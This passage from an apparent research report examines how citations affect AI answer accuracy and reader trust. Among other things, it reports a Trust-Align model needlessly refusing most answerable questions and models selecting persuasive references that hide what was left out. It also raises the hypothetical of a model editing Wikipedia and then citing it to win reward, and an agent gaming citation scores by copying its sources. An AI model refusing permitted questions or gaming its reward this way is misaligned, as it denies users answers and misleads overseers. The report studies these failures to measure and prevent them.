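Trust-Align prevented 106 answers that the documents could not support, but also caused 59 needless refusals. Not all of those 106 answers would have been false, because a model can answer correctly without support from the documents. With Trust-Align, answers included a slightly larger share of the available reference answers, averaged over the questions each model attempted (54.6%, against 52.9%). However, a combined score that also penalized needless refusals was lower (59.8, against 63.2).

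The same model declined a much larger share of answerable questions on ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions that was not part of its training. It answered only 7% of them. The published scores imply that about 31% were answerable from the documents, so the model must have declined at least three-quarters of the questions it could have answered.

Thakur and colleagues tested another Trust-Align model, based on Qwen2.5 3B, on 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions about Minecraft. The training raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Some newer models without this training declined nearly as many of the unanswerable questions and attempted far more of the answerable ones.

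| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined (%) | Answerable questions attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0 | 99.4 |

Gemma 4 31B needlessly declined about 30 of the 700 answerable questions, while the Trust-Align model declined about 395. Gemma had helped select the questions, which may have favored it, but the gap is large. Much of the needless refusal that looks like a side effect of making answers reliable may therefore come from using a small model that can't distinguish documents that answer the question from those that don't. However, newer or larger models were not reliably better at declining, as Qwen3-Next shows.

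### How a score should count omissions

Leaving something out is sometimes the right decision. An assistant that can't find a source for a child's dose of a drug should say so instead of giving a number from memory, even if the number would usually be right. The parent can then ask a pharmacist. A score that treats every refusal as a failure would push developers to build assistants that guess.

Song and colleagues' Trust-Score penalizes both unsupported answers and needless refusals, but it gives no credit for true facts that are missing from the documents. Suppose a reader needs four facts and the documents contain two. A model that gives those two and stops gets full marks for content, although the reader still lacks the other two. The score is a sensible test of how well a model uses its documents, which was the researchers' aim, but it doesn't measure what readers lose when the documents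 are incomplete.

For questions with a single answer, a simple alternative is to add 1 point for a true answer, subtract a penalty *c* for a false one and give 0 for declining. If an answer has probability *p* of being true, the expected score from giving it is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Answering does more good than harm on average when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a false answer divided by the good of a true one. If a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good (*c* = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false answer does nine times as much harm (*c* = 9), it should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

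The same calculation applies to GopherCite's refusals if its plausible and supported answers count as true. On factual questions, declining gave up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, so it was worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer was at least 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On explanations, the threshold was about 0.6 times. But ratings of support are a poor substitute for truth on questions like those in TruthfulQA, where the answer about firemen would score well.

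Evaluations of long answers should separately count the true points the reader needed, the needed points that are missing, and the false statements. A single score can hide the difference between omissions and errors. In the audit of health overviews, most of the marks lost for accuracy were for missing content. Someone also has to list the needed points without looking at the retrieved pages, or the list will have the same gaps they do.

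An omission should do less harm if the answer mentions it. A parent who reads that the assistant found no reliable dose knows to look elsewhere, but a concertgoer who reads three correct facts about the evening can't tell that a warning is missing. The assistant can include that warning as its own conclusion and cite all three pages so the reader can check the times.

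## How citations affect confidence in models and readers

A model that searches and finds nothing useful may become more likely to answer because it now has something to read, even though it should generally decline. Similarly, readers can trust an answer more because it has sources, even if they never open them.

### Why models decline less often with documents

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the documents given to the model were enough to answer them. They counted documents as sufficient if someone could give a plausible and definite answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the documents add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition tests whether the documents support an answer, and that answer doesn't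 have to be true.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did the sorting, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then compared how often three leading models of the time declined to answer with and without documents.

| Model | Declined without documents (%) | Declined with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |

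Part of the drop is expected, since many of the documents did contain the answer. Gemini must also have been able to answer some questions from its training, so its 100% rate probably reflects how it interpreted the instructions. The questions with insufficient documents are better evidence. On those, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined to answer, especially when a question required combining several facts.

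Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all makes a model more confident. They didn't compare the models' confidence with and without documents, so this is a guess. Making a model decline whenever its documents are insufficient wouldn't work well, because the leading models still answered 35–62% of those questions correctly. They sometimes knew the answer already, and sometimes guessed right on a yes-or-no question. The researchers got better results when they decided whether a model should decline by using both its own estimate of whether it was right and a judgment of whether the documents were sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers, among those the models gave, by up to 2–10%.

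### Whether stated confidence still matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

The current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports tests from August 2026 in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models answered 783 questions about dated facts. The models could have learned all the answers in training. They answered each question with search turned off and again with search available, and stated their confidence both times. Search raised accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5 and from 73.1% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Kale found that calibration got worse across the models because their confidence rose too much.

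Accuracy and overconfidence can rise together. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 78% (these numbers are invented). With search, it is right 90% of the time, but its average confidence is 99%. The user gets fewer wrong answers, but the model is nearly certain of those too, so its stated confidence no longer helps the user spot them.

More searching isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it chose not to search, 86% when it searched once and 65% when it searched twice, probably because it searched again when a question was hard.

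Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was in its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, its average confidence in them was 88% when it answered from memory, 90% when it could search, and 95% after further training in how to search. On a set of math problems, running code instead lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 91%, and to 89% after training. According to the researchers, this is because code returns a definite result the model can check its reasoning against, while search returns a mixture of good and bad information.

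These averages cover only the questions that all three versions of the model got wrong, which leaves out every question where search helped. Over all the questions, the model's confidence may have become more realistic. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 15.5% from memory and 43.1% after training. If its confidence from memory averaged about 88% on all questions, it exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. After training, the gap could have been at most 57 points, even if the model was completely certain of every answer.

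Other results are mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, found that search consistently improved forecasts about the economy and sports but often had no effect on forecasts about politics, science and technology, or made them worse. It also cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions.

These experiments varied documents or tools, but none varied whether the model had to cite. AuthorityBench did vary citations, but it put them in the user's question and counted errors instead of measuring confidence. So it is reasonable to worry that searching makes models overconfident, but there is no good evidence on whether requiring citations adds to the problem.

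### Citations and readers' trust

The evidence about readers is better, because researchers can show people the same answer with and without citations. In spring 2024, Li and Aral had 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). They randomly assigned some participants to see reference links and others to see the same text without them.

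Links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are small. The increase in trust is less than 2% of the scale's range. In a stricter test that the researchers also ran, the probability of such a result by chance was about 3%. Colored highlighting that marked uncertain statements lowered trust by 0.16.

Li and Aral also tested bad links on seven of the nine answers. For each participant, three of the seven had one link that was broken or irrelevant. Trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, which could easily be chance. Li and Aral conclude that people trust references whether or not they are valid. That conclusion is fair for a single bad link, but the experiment can't show what would happen if every citation in an answer were fake.

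The researchers left out the other two answers because Google had already made mistakes in them. One was about how governments fight inflation. It wrongly recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer too.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered, and software then searched Google for pages that matched the answer. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the matching pages with random ones it had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, which showed its web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

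Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but five citations didn't raise trust more than one did. The researchers randomly assigned both the number of citations and their relevance, so these comparisons are evidence of cause and effect. The results are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

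Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. The two kinds looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, so the difference must come from participants who checked at least some of their citations, or from chance.

Participants who checked a citation gave the answer a lower rating. But participants chose whether to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, and Ding and colleagues favor this explanation. When participants checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73), though that comparison isn't randomized either.

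In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in more natural conditions. Visitors to a website asked whatever they liked, read answers from two unnamed search assistants and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes in spring 2025 and found that people tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

A judge model compared the claims in about 800 conversations with the cited pages. The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes. The association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.27) as for citations that supported their claims (0.29). Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

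Miroyan and colleagues emphasize that this analysis is only correlational. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. The two randomized experiments are stronger evidence that citations themselves raise trust. The votes show that people also prefer answers with more citations when they ask questions they care about.

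### How often readers open the sources

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that people clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. The figure comes from the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. It includes many searches where people had little reason to check anything, such as looking up the date of a holiday.

People check citations more often in experiments, though still not very often. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had any. Doing so shows only an address, so they can have read a cited page for even fewer answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions along with AI answers, and participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that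 had them. Most participants (189) never opened any, while 45 did so every time they could. Participants were supposed to find the right answer and could not search elsewhere, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

Checking also seems to fade with practice. In Li and Aral's study, participants who were given links spent about six seconds longer per answer than those who weren't, and most of that extra time came in the first three answers. People who use an assistant every day may therefore have stopped checking.

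A warning that an answer is uncertain might prompt readers to check its sources. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that participants checked the source 70% of the time when the answer began with an admission of uncertainty, and 30% of the time otherwise. The study had only six participants, so it justifies a larger test but little more. A model that becomes overconfident after searching would also give such warnings too rarely.

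None of these studies measured how often people check before an important decision, such as whether to stop taking a drug. The rate is probably higher than 1%, but nobody seems to know by how much.

### When sources help readers reject wrong answers

Higher trust doesn't necessarily mean people believe more false claims. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly, because they knew which answers were true. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the researchers randomly assigned the combinations to the questions.

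The last column of the table gives the share of participants' own final answers that were correct, averaged over the cases where Theta was right and the cases where it was wrong.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Participants' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2 | 67.2 | 44.5 |
| Answer and sources | 68.2 | 73.4 | 52.6 |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8 | 78.2 | 47.7 |
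| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9 | 79.9 | 51.5 |

Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. An explanation made them more likely to accept both. Since chatbots nearly always explain their answers, the last two rows are closest to ordinary use. In those rows, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points, but more than three-quarters of participants still accepted the wrong answers.

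Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta's wrong answers had no explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of the final answers were false. So sources can reduce the number of people who are misled and still raise average confidence.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. Those who had sources but didn't open them were correct 24% of the time, and those without sources 20%. Participants chose whether to click, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with.

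The study's conditions made sources more likely to help readers catch mistakes. The researchers got wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to argue for the wrong side of questions that published facts could settle. They then added real pages that were mostly right, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding that it contradicted Theta. A source like the fan page about George Harrison would only have confirmed the mistake.

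The experiment is therefore consistent with the studies of trust, since citations can make most readers slightly more trusting while helping a minority catch errors. They help most when a reader opens the source and can easily see that it disagrees with the answer. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, a participant asked ChatGPT a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first but corrected it after checking the sources, because a single number was enough to expose the mistake.

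Even without a source, readers may be less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. Theta's explanation for one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. When an explanation contradicted itself like this, 69.7% of participants agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

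A long source, such as the decision in *Byrd v. State*, protects readers much less, because few of them will read that much for every citation. This is one argument for showing them a short quotation instead of only a link.

### How fewer errors can leave more people misinformed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each read one claim from an AI assistant. Without citations, 10% of the claims are false, and readers accept 60% of claims, whether true or false. The developer then requires citations, which lowers the share of false claims to 9%. One reader in ten checks the source, and a third of those who check a false claim still accept it. The other readers see the citation but don't open it, and they accept 80% of claims, whether true or false.

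| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Readers shown a false claim | 1,000 | 900 |
| Accept it after checking the source | 0 | 30 (a third of 90) |
| Accept it without checking | 600 | 648 (80% of 810) |
| Total who believe a false claim | 600 | 678 |

With citations, the assistant makes fewer errors, but 78 more people believe something false. The number of readers who accept a true claim also rises, from 5,400 (60% of 9,000) to at least 6,552, counting only those who don't check. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false belief does.

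The result depends heavily on how much unchecked acceptance rises. If it rose from 60% to 70% instead of 80%, 597 people would believe a false claim, almost the same as before. No experiment described here found a rise as large as 20 points, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, acceptance of wrong answers fell. The example shows that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer false beliefs, but it doesn't show that citation requirements usually increase them.

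More checking would help if readers could find the errors by reading the sources. If 80% of readers who didn't check a claim accepted it, the rule would reduce the number of false beliefs once about 29% of readers checked. But if the false claims came from unreliable pages that supported them, checking could increase the number of false beliefs. If 90% of the people who checked such a claim accepted it, there would be 729 false beliefs when one reader in ten checked and 765 when half did.

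## Exact quotations, training rewards and checks before the answer is shown

A developer can make a citation rule stricter by requiring exact quotations, because software can check whether the quoted words are in the source. Developers can also reward a model for good citations during training, or have a program check a draft against its sources before the user sees it. Most tests of these methods again measure whether the sources support the answers, but a few measure whether the answers are true.

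### Exact quotations

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions. A language model had written the questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One question asks how to classify the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes and a reading of 145/90. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every clinical claim with a short quotation, copied word for word.

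The researchers put each claim through three checks:

1. Covered: software checked whether a citation followed the claim.
2. Verbatim: software checked whether the quoted words were in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
3. Fully supported: a judge model decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. It saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline.

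The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check and all earlier ones. The last column also includes claims whose missing evidence turned up in a later search of the same sections.

| Model | Covered | Verbatim | Fully supported | After searching for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
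| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most models could copy accurately, and every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the verbatim check. But its quotations often supported only part of the claim. In one answer, it advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

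Opus 5 had 345 partially supported claims with a gap of this kind. For each one, a language model searched the guideline sections for words that supplied the missing part, and software confirmed that the words were there. The search succeeded for 316 claims, which raised Opus 5's total from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 therefore failed mostly because it chose poor evidence for claims that the guidelines contained. The 85.1% may be slightly too high, because no second judge checked that the new words filled the gap.

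That left 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims, and some of these are more worrying. Forty made a stronger recommendation than the quotation did, nine applied it to a wider group of patients, and five turned an association into a cause. These three kinds of mismatch made up 8% of Opus 5's claims and 4% of GPT-5.4's. The researchers didn't look for better quotations in these cases, so the guidelines may support some of these claims too.

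The instructions probably lowered Opus 5's score by asking for short quotations and short answers. Opus 5 packed a lot into each sentence, and 52% of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on claims under 25 words, where its quotations fully supported 59% of claims, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers asked for a passage that supported every point, Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Some of Opus 5's gain may be due to chance, since it scored about 43% in two repeats with the original instructions.

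This standard is much stricter than SourceCheckup's, which compares a statement with the whole cited page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that it still measures support, not clinical correctness. They also didn't test the models without the quotation rule, so the study can't show whether quoting reduces false claims.

A verbatim check prevents a tool from attributing invented text to a real source, as Westlaw's did when it added a paragraph to a bankruptcy rule. It would not have caught GopherCite's answer about firemen, which came with an accurate quotation.

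### Training on what raters find convincing

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) is an early example of training a model to cite. GPT-3 first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations in which people searched the web and saved quotations to answer questions, most of them from Reddit. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating.

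On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which beat GPT-3 on both measures. With one of the two prompts the researchers tried, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, a reply that the test counts as truthful. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, and sometimes relied on very unreliable sources. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

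These results show that a model trained to search and cite can also become more truthful, but citing may not be the reason. WebGPT could read web pages and GPT-3 could not, and WebGPT's raters were told to favor trustworthy sources. The scoring also differed, since people scored WebGPT's answers and GPT-3's were scored automatically.

Nakano and colleagues' warning about persuasive references applies to this kind of training, because a rater who sees only the references a model selected can't tell what the model left out. They saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

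The WebGPT paper also describes a more extreme possibility, that a model able to fill in web forms might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it. Training would reinforce this trick if it produced convincing answers. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only search and follow links.

### Rewarding citation quality directly

Newer systems use a judge model to score citations during training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters this way. Part of its reward was

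citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to retrieved text

The score for each claim is

claim score = 2*rp* ÷ (*r* + *p*)

Here *r* is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none of it. The value of *p* is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If both are 0, the score is 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge thinks it doesn't need one and 0 if the judge thinks it does.

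Suppose an answer has four claims. The first has full support and scores 1. The second has partial support and scores 0.67. The third needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The fourth is common knowledge and scores 1. The four scores average 0.67. If all the citations point to retrieved text, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

This formula doesn't measure whether the claims are true or the sources reliable. An answer with real citations that support none of its claims would still earn 0.4. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines its two components with the same weights. Its judge can rate a claim as fully supported when the source supports "most information" in it, so a claim with one wrong detail could earn full credit.

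DR Tulu's main reward came from a checklist for each question. A language model wrote the checklist from search results and updated it during training, which helped deal with cheating. For example, an agent can raise its citation precision by copying its sources word for word, much as Bing Chat did, and a new checklist item can penalize this.

Average accuracy on three sets of short-answer questions did rise, from 58.0% before this stage of training to 61.3% after it. Most of the gain came from one set, WebWalkerQA, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. On SimpleQA, it rose only from 75.5% to 75.9%.

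The citation reward probably contributed little to this improvement. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches and kept the citation reward in only one. The branches performed about equally well, and the researchers credit the checklists for the improvement.

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a citation reward can improve accuracy. They trained search agents on questions that require several steps, such as identifying a person from a series of clues. Before training, a language model split each question into separate facts. An agent got credit for a fact only if its answer named the people or things involved, its cited pages supported the fact, and the fact was part of a chain of evidence leading to the final answer.

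The full reward was

reward = 0.7 × *C* + 0.3 × *C* × *S*

where *C* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *S* is the share of facts that earned credit, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. A correct answer earns 0.7 with no credited facts, 0.85 when *S* is one half, and 1 when *S* is 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

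The table gives the accuracy of the smaller of two agents, which had 4 billion parameters, averaged over four benchmarks. An answer counts as accurate if it matches a reference answer, so accuracy here measures truth.

| Reward | Weight of the citation part | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0 | 28.7 |
| Citations in correct answers | 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Citations in correct answers | 0.3 | 36.6 |
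| Citations in correct answers | 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Citations in all answers, including wrong ones | 0.3 | 27.1 |

For a larger agent with 30 billion parameters, the citation part raised average accuracy from 37.0% to 43.0%. In a sample of questions with about ten facts each, the agent's cited pages supported 6.2 facts before this training, 5.3 after training on correct answers only, and 6.6 after training with the citation part.

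Giving wrong answers credit for their citations removed the benefit. The researchers explain that when an agent rarely finds the correct answer, as often happens early in training, a wrong answer with good citations can be one of its highest-scoring attempts, so training reinforces it. Too much weight on citations also seemed to interfere with finding the answer, although the differences in results between citation weights may be partly due to chance.

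The gain may come from more thorough checking rather than from citing itself. An agent has to check every clue in the question to earn full credit, and agents trained this way searched more. An agent rewarded for checking every clue might improve as much even if it cited nothing. This reward also requires a known correct answer, which developers don't have for many of the questions people ask.

Other papers report gains in both citations and answers. *MCite-RL* (2026), which covers questions about visual documents, reports better performance with a citation reward than without one. The reward also made the model less uncertain about what to write, which helps only when the answer is right. *C²-Cite* (2026) improved on FRONT, an earlier training method, by an average of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in correctness. But it also found that FRONT could give worse answers than another method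 despite having better citations.

None of these rewards tests whether a citation is faithful. Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable improvement from rewarding correct answers alone. For training, they propose planting words from a model's answer in a passage it did not cite, then penalizing the model if it switches its citation to that passage.

### Checking and revising a draft

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check each draft. A typical checking program works in a loop:

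1. It splits the draft into claims.
2. It opens the source cited for each claim.
3. A judge model decides whether the source supports the claim.
4. If it doesn't, the program looks for a better source, rewrites the claim to fit the source, or deletes it.
5. The program checks the revised answer again.

For example, Citation-Enhanced Generation rewrites unsupported claims until a citation backs every sentence, according to Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026).

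Good measurements of how such loops affect the number of false claims are hard to find, but two earlier results allow rough estimates. If a program had deleted every Claude Opus 5 claim that its quotations didn't fully support, 244 of 658 claims would have remained. If it had searched for better quotations first, about 560 would have remained. Deleting too early can therefore remove hundreds of claims for which evidence was already available.

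The other estimate uses Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, where support was only a weak sign of a correct answer. Deleting every unsupported claim would have removed a third of the text and raised the share of claims that came from correct overviews only from about 92% to 94%. These percentages are based on whether each overview answered the main question correctly, not on whether each claim was true, so the effect on false claims could be larger or smaller. A loop that deletes unsupported claims would help more where a model often misreads sources that are usually right.

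Rewriting a claim to fit its source can make a true claim false. Suppose a model correctly writes from memory that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the program finds only the fan page with the wrong birth year. The program will change the answer to 26 and cite the page. A safer program would look for a second source before changing a claim, and mark the claim as disputed if the sources disagree.

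The checker also has to look at several sources together, or it will delete conclusions such as the warning about the last train.

### Checking that references exist

Some checkers test only whether a reference is real. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one for scientific papers. The checker extracts each reference's title, authors and other details and compares them with references it has already verified. If it finds no close match, it searches the web, then Google Scholar and other scholarly records. It marks a reference as fake if it finds no such work or if an important detail is wrong.

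The researchers tested the checker on references from real manuscripts and publication records. It caught 444 of 467 fake references (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine ones (5%). Whether these error rates are good enough depends on how common fakes are. In lists that models write from memory, where about half the references may be invented, about 95% of the checker's flags would be right. In published conference papers, about one reference in 3,600 is untraceable, so at the same error rates the checker would wrongly flag about 186 genuine references for every invented one. The true ratio would be somewhat better because the checker also catches real works with wrong details, but a person would still have to review every flag.

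The results also depend on the test set. Shi and colleagues made a second set by altering genuine references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in that set, but wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts and records. References in real documents contain abbreviations, missing details and other irregularities, so a checker that does well on tidy examples may be unreliable on a real bibliography.

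CiteAudit doesn't check whether a paper supports the claim that cites it. It would approve the eye study that a model cited as evidence of a vaccine's effectiveness, as long as the bibliographic details were correct.

### Keeping bibliographic data away from the model

A system can also prevent errors in references by never letting the model write them. Szeider built a tool that connects a model to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches the database and chooses a record. Software then copies that record straight into a file, so the model cannot change an author's name or invent a page number.

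Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table gives the average percentages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP, with the model writing the reference | DBLP, with software copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
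| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| No paper found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Access to the database was enough to eliminate wrong details, such as the name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" turning into "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying the record directly also eliminated missing details. But the model still chose the wrong paper about 16% of the time, often because the description fitted several. The test favored the database, since every paper in the test came from DBLP.

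Quotations can work the same way. If the system numbers the sentences in a source, the model only has to give a number, and software can copy the words. This would have helped Claude Haiku 4.5, which miscopied 31% of its quotations, but not Claude Opus 5, whose problem was choosing which words to quote.

### Searching for contrary evidence

All these checks begin with the evidence the model selected. To deal with selective sourcing, Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim, as in a debate. They didn't test the idea, but a simple calculation shows what it could add.

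In the earlier example, a model's answers are right 70% of the time. Each relevant page agrees with a right answer 90% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time. Suppose the system reads five pages and reports all of them, and the pages' errors are independent.

| Pages that agree | Pages that disagree | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 3 | 6% |

For four pages in agreement and one against, the calculation is

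(0.7 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 0.96

A system that shows only one supporting page would give the reader the same citation and pass a support check in both cases.

The contrary search has to look for specific ways the claim could be wrong. For a court decision, that means checking whether a later court overturned it, which would have shown that the rule about searching cars in California was outdated. For a medical guideline, it means looking for a newer version. A search for any page that disagrees would be much less useful, because people on the web dispute almost everything.

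It also fails in a data void, where there is no contrary page to find. If ten sites copy the same story, counting them as independent sources would make the calculated confidence far too high.

### Which errors each measure catches

The table compares these measures with three discussed earlier: removing the source, limiting the model to approved sources, and listing the points an answer needs. "Partly" means that a measure catches some errors of that kind or makes them less likely. No experiment has compared all of these measures, so the entries are judgments based on how each one works and on the results above.

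| Measure | Invented reference | Misreading | Unfaithful citation | Unreliable source | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations that software checks | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Reward for supported citations | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Reward for correct answers with supported citations | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Checking each claim against its source | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, and deleting claims can add omissions |
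| Checking that references exist | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Copying references from a database | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Asking again with the source changed or removed | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Searching for contrary evidence | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Allowing only approved sources | Partly | No | No | Partly | No, and it can add omissions |
| Comparing the answer with a list of needed points | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the list is complete |
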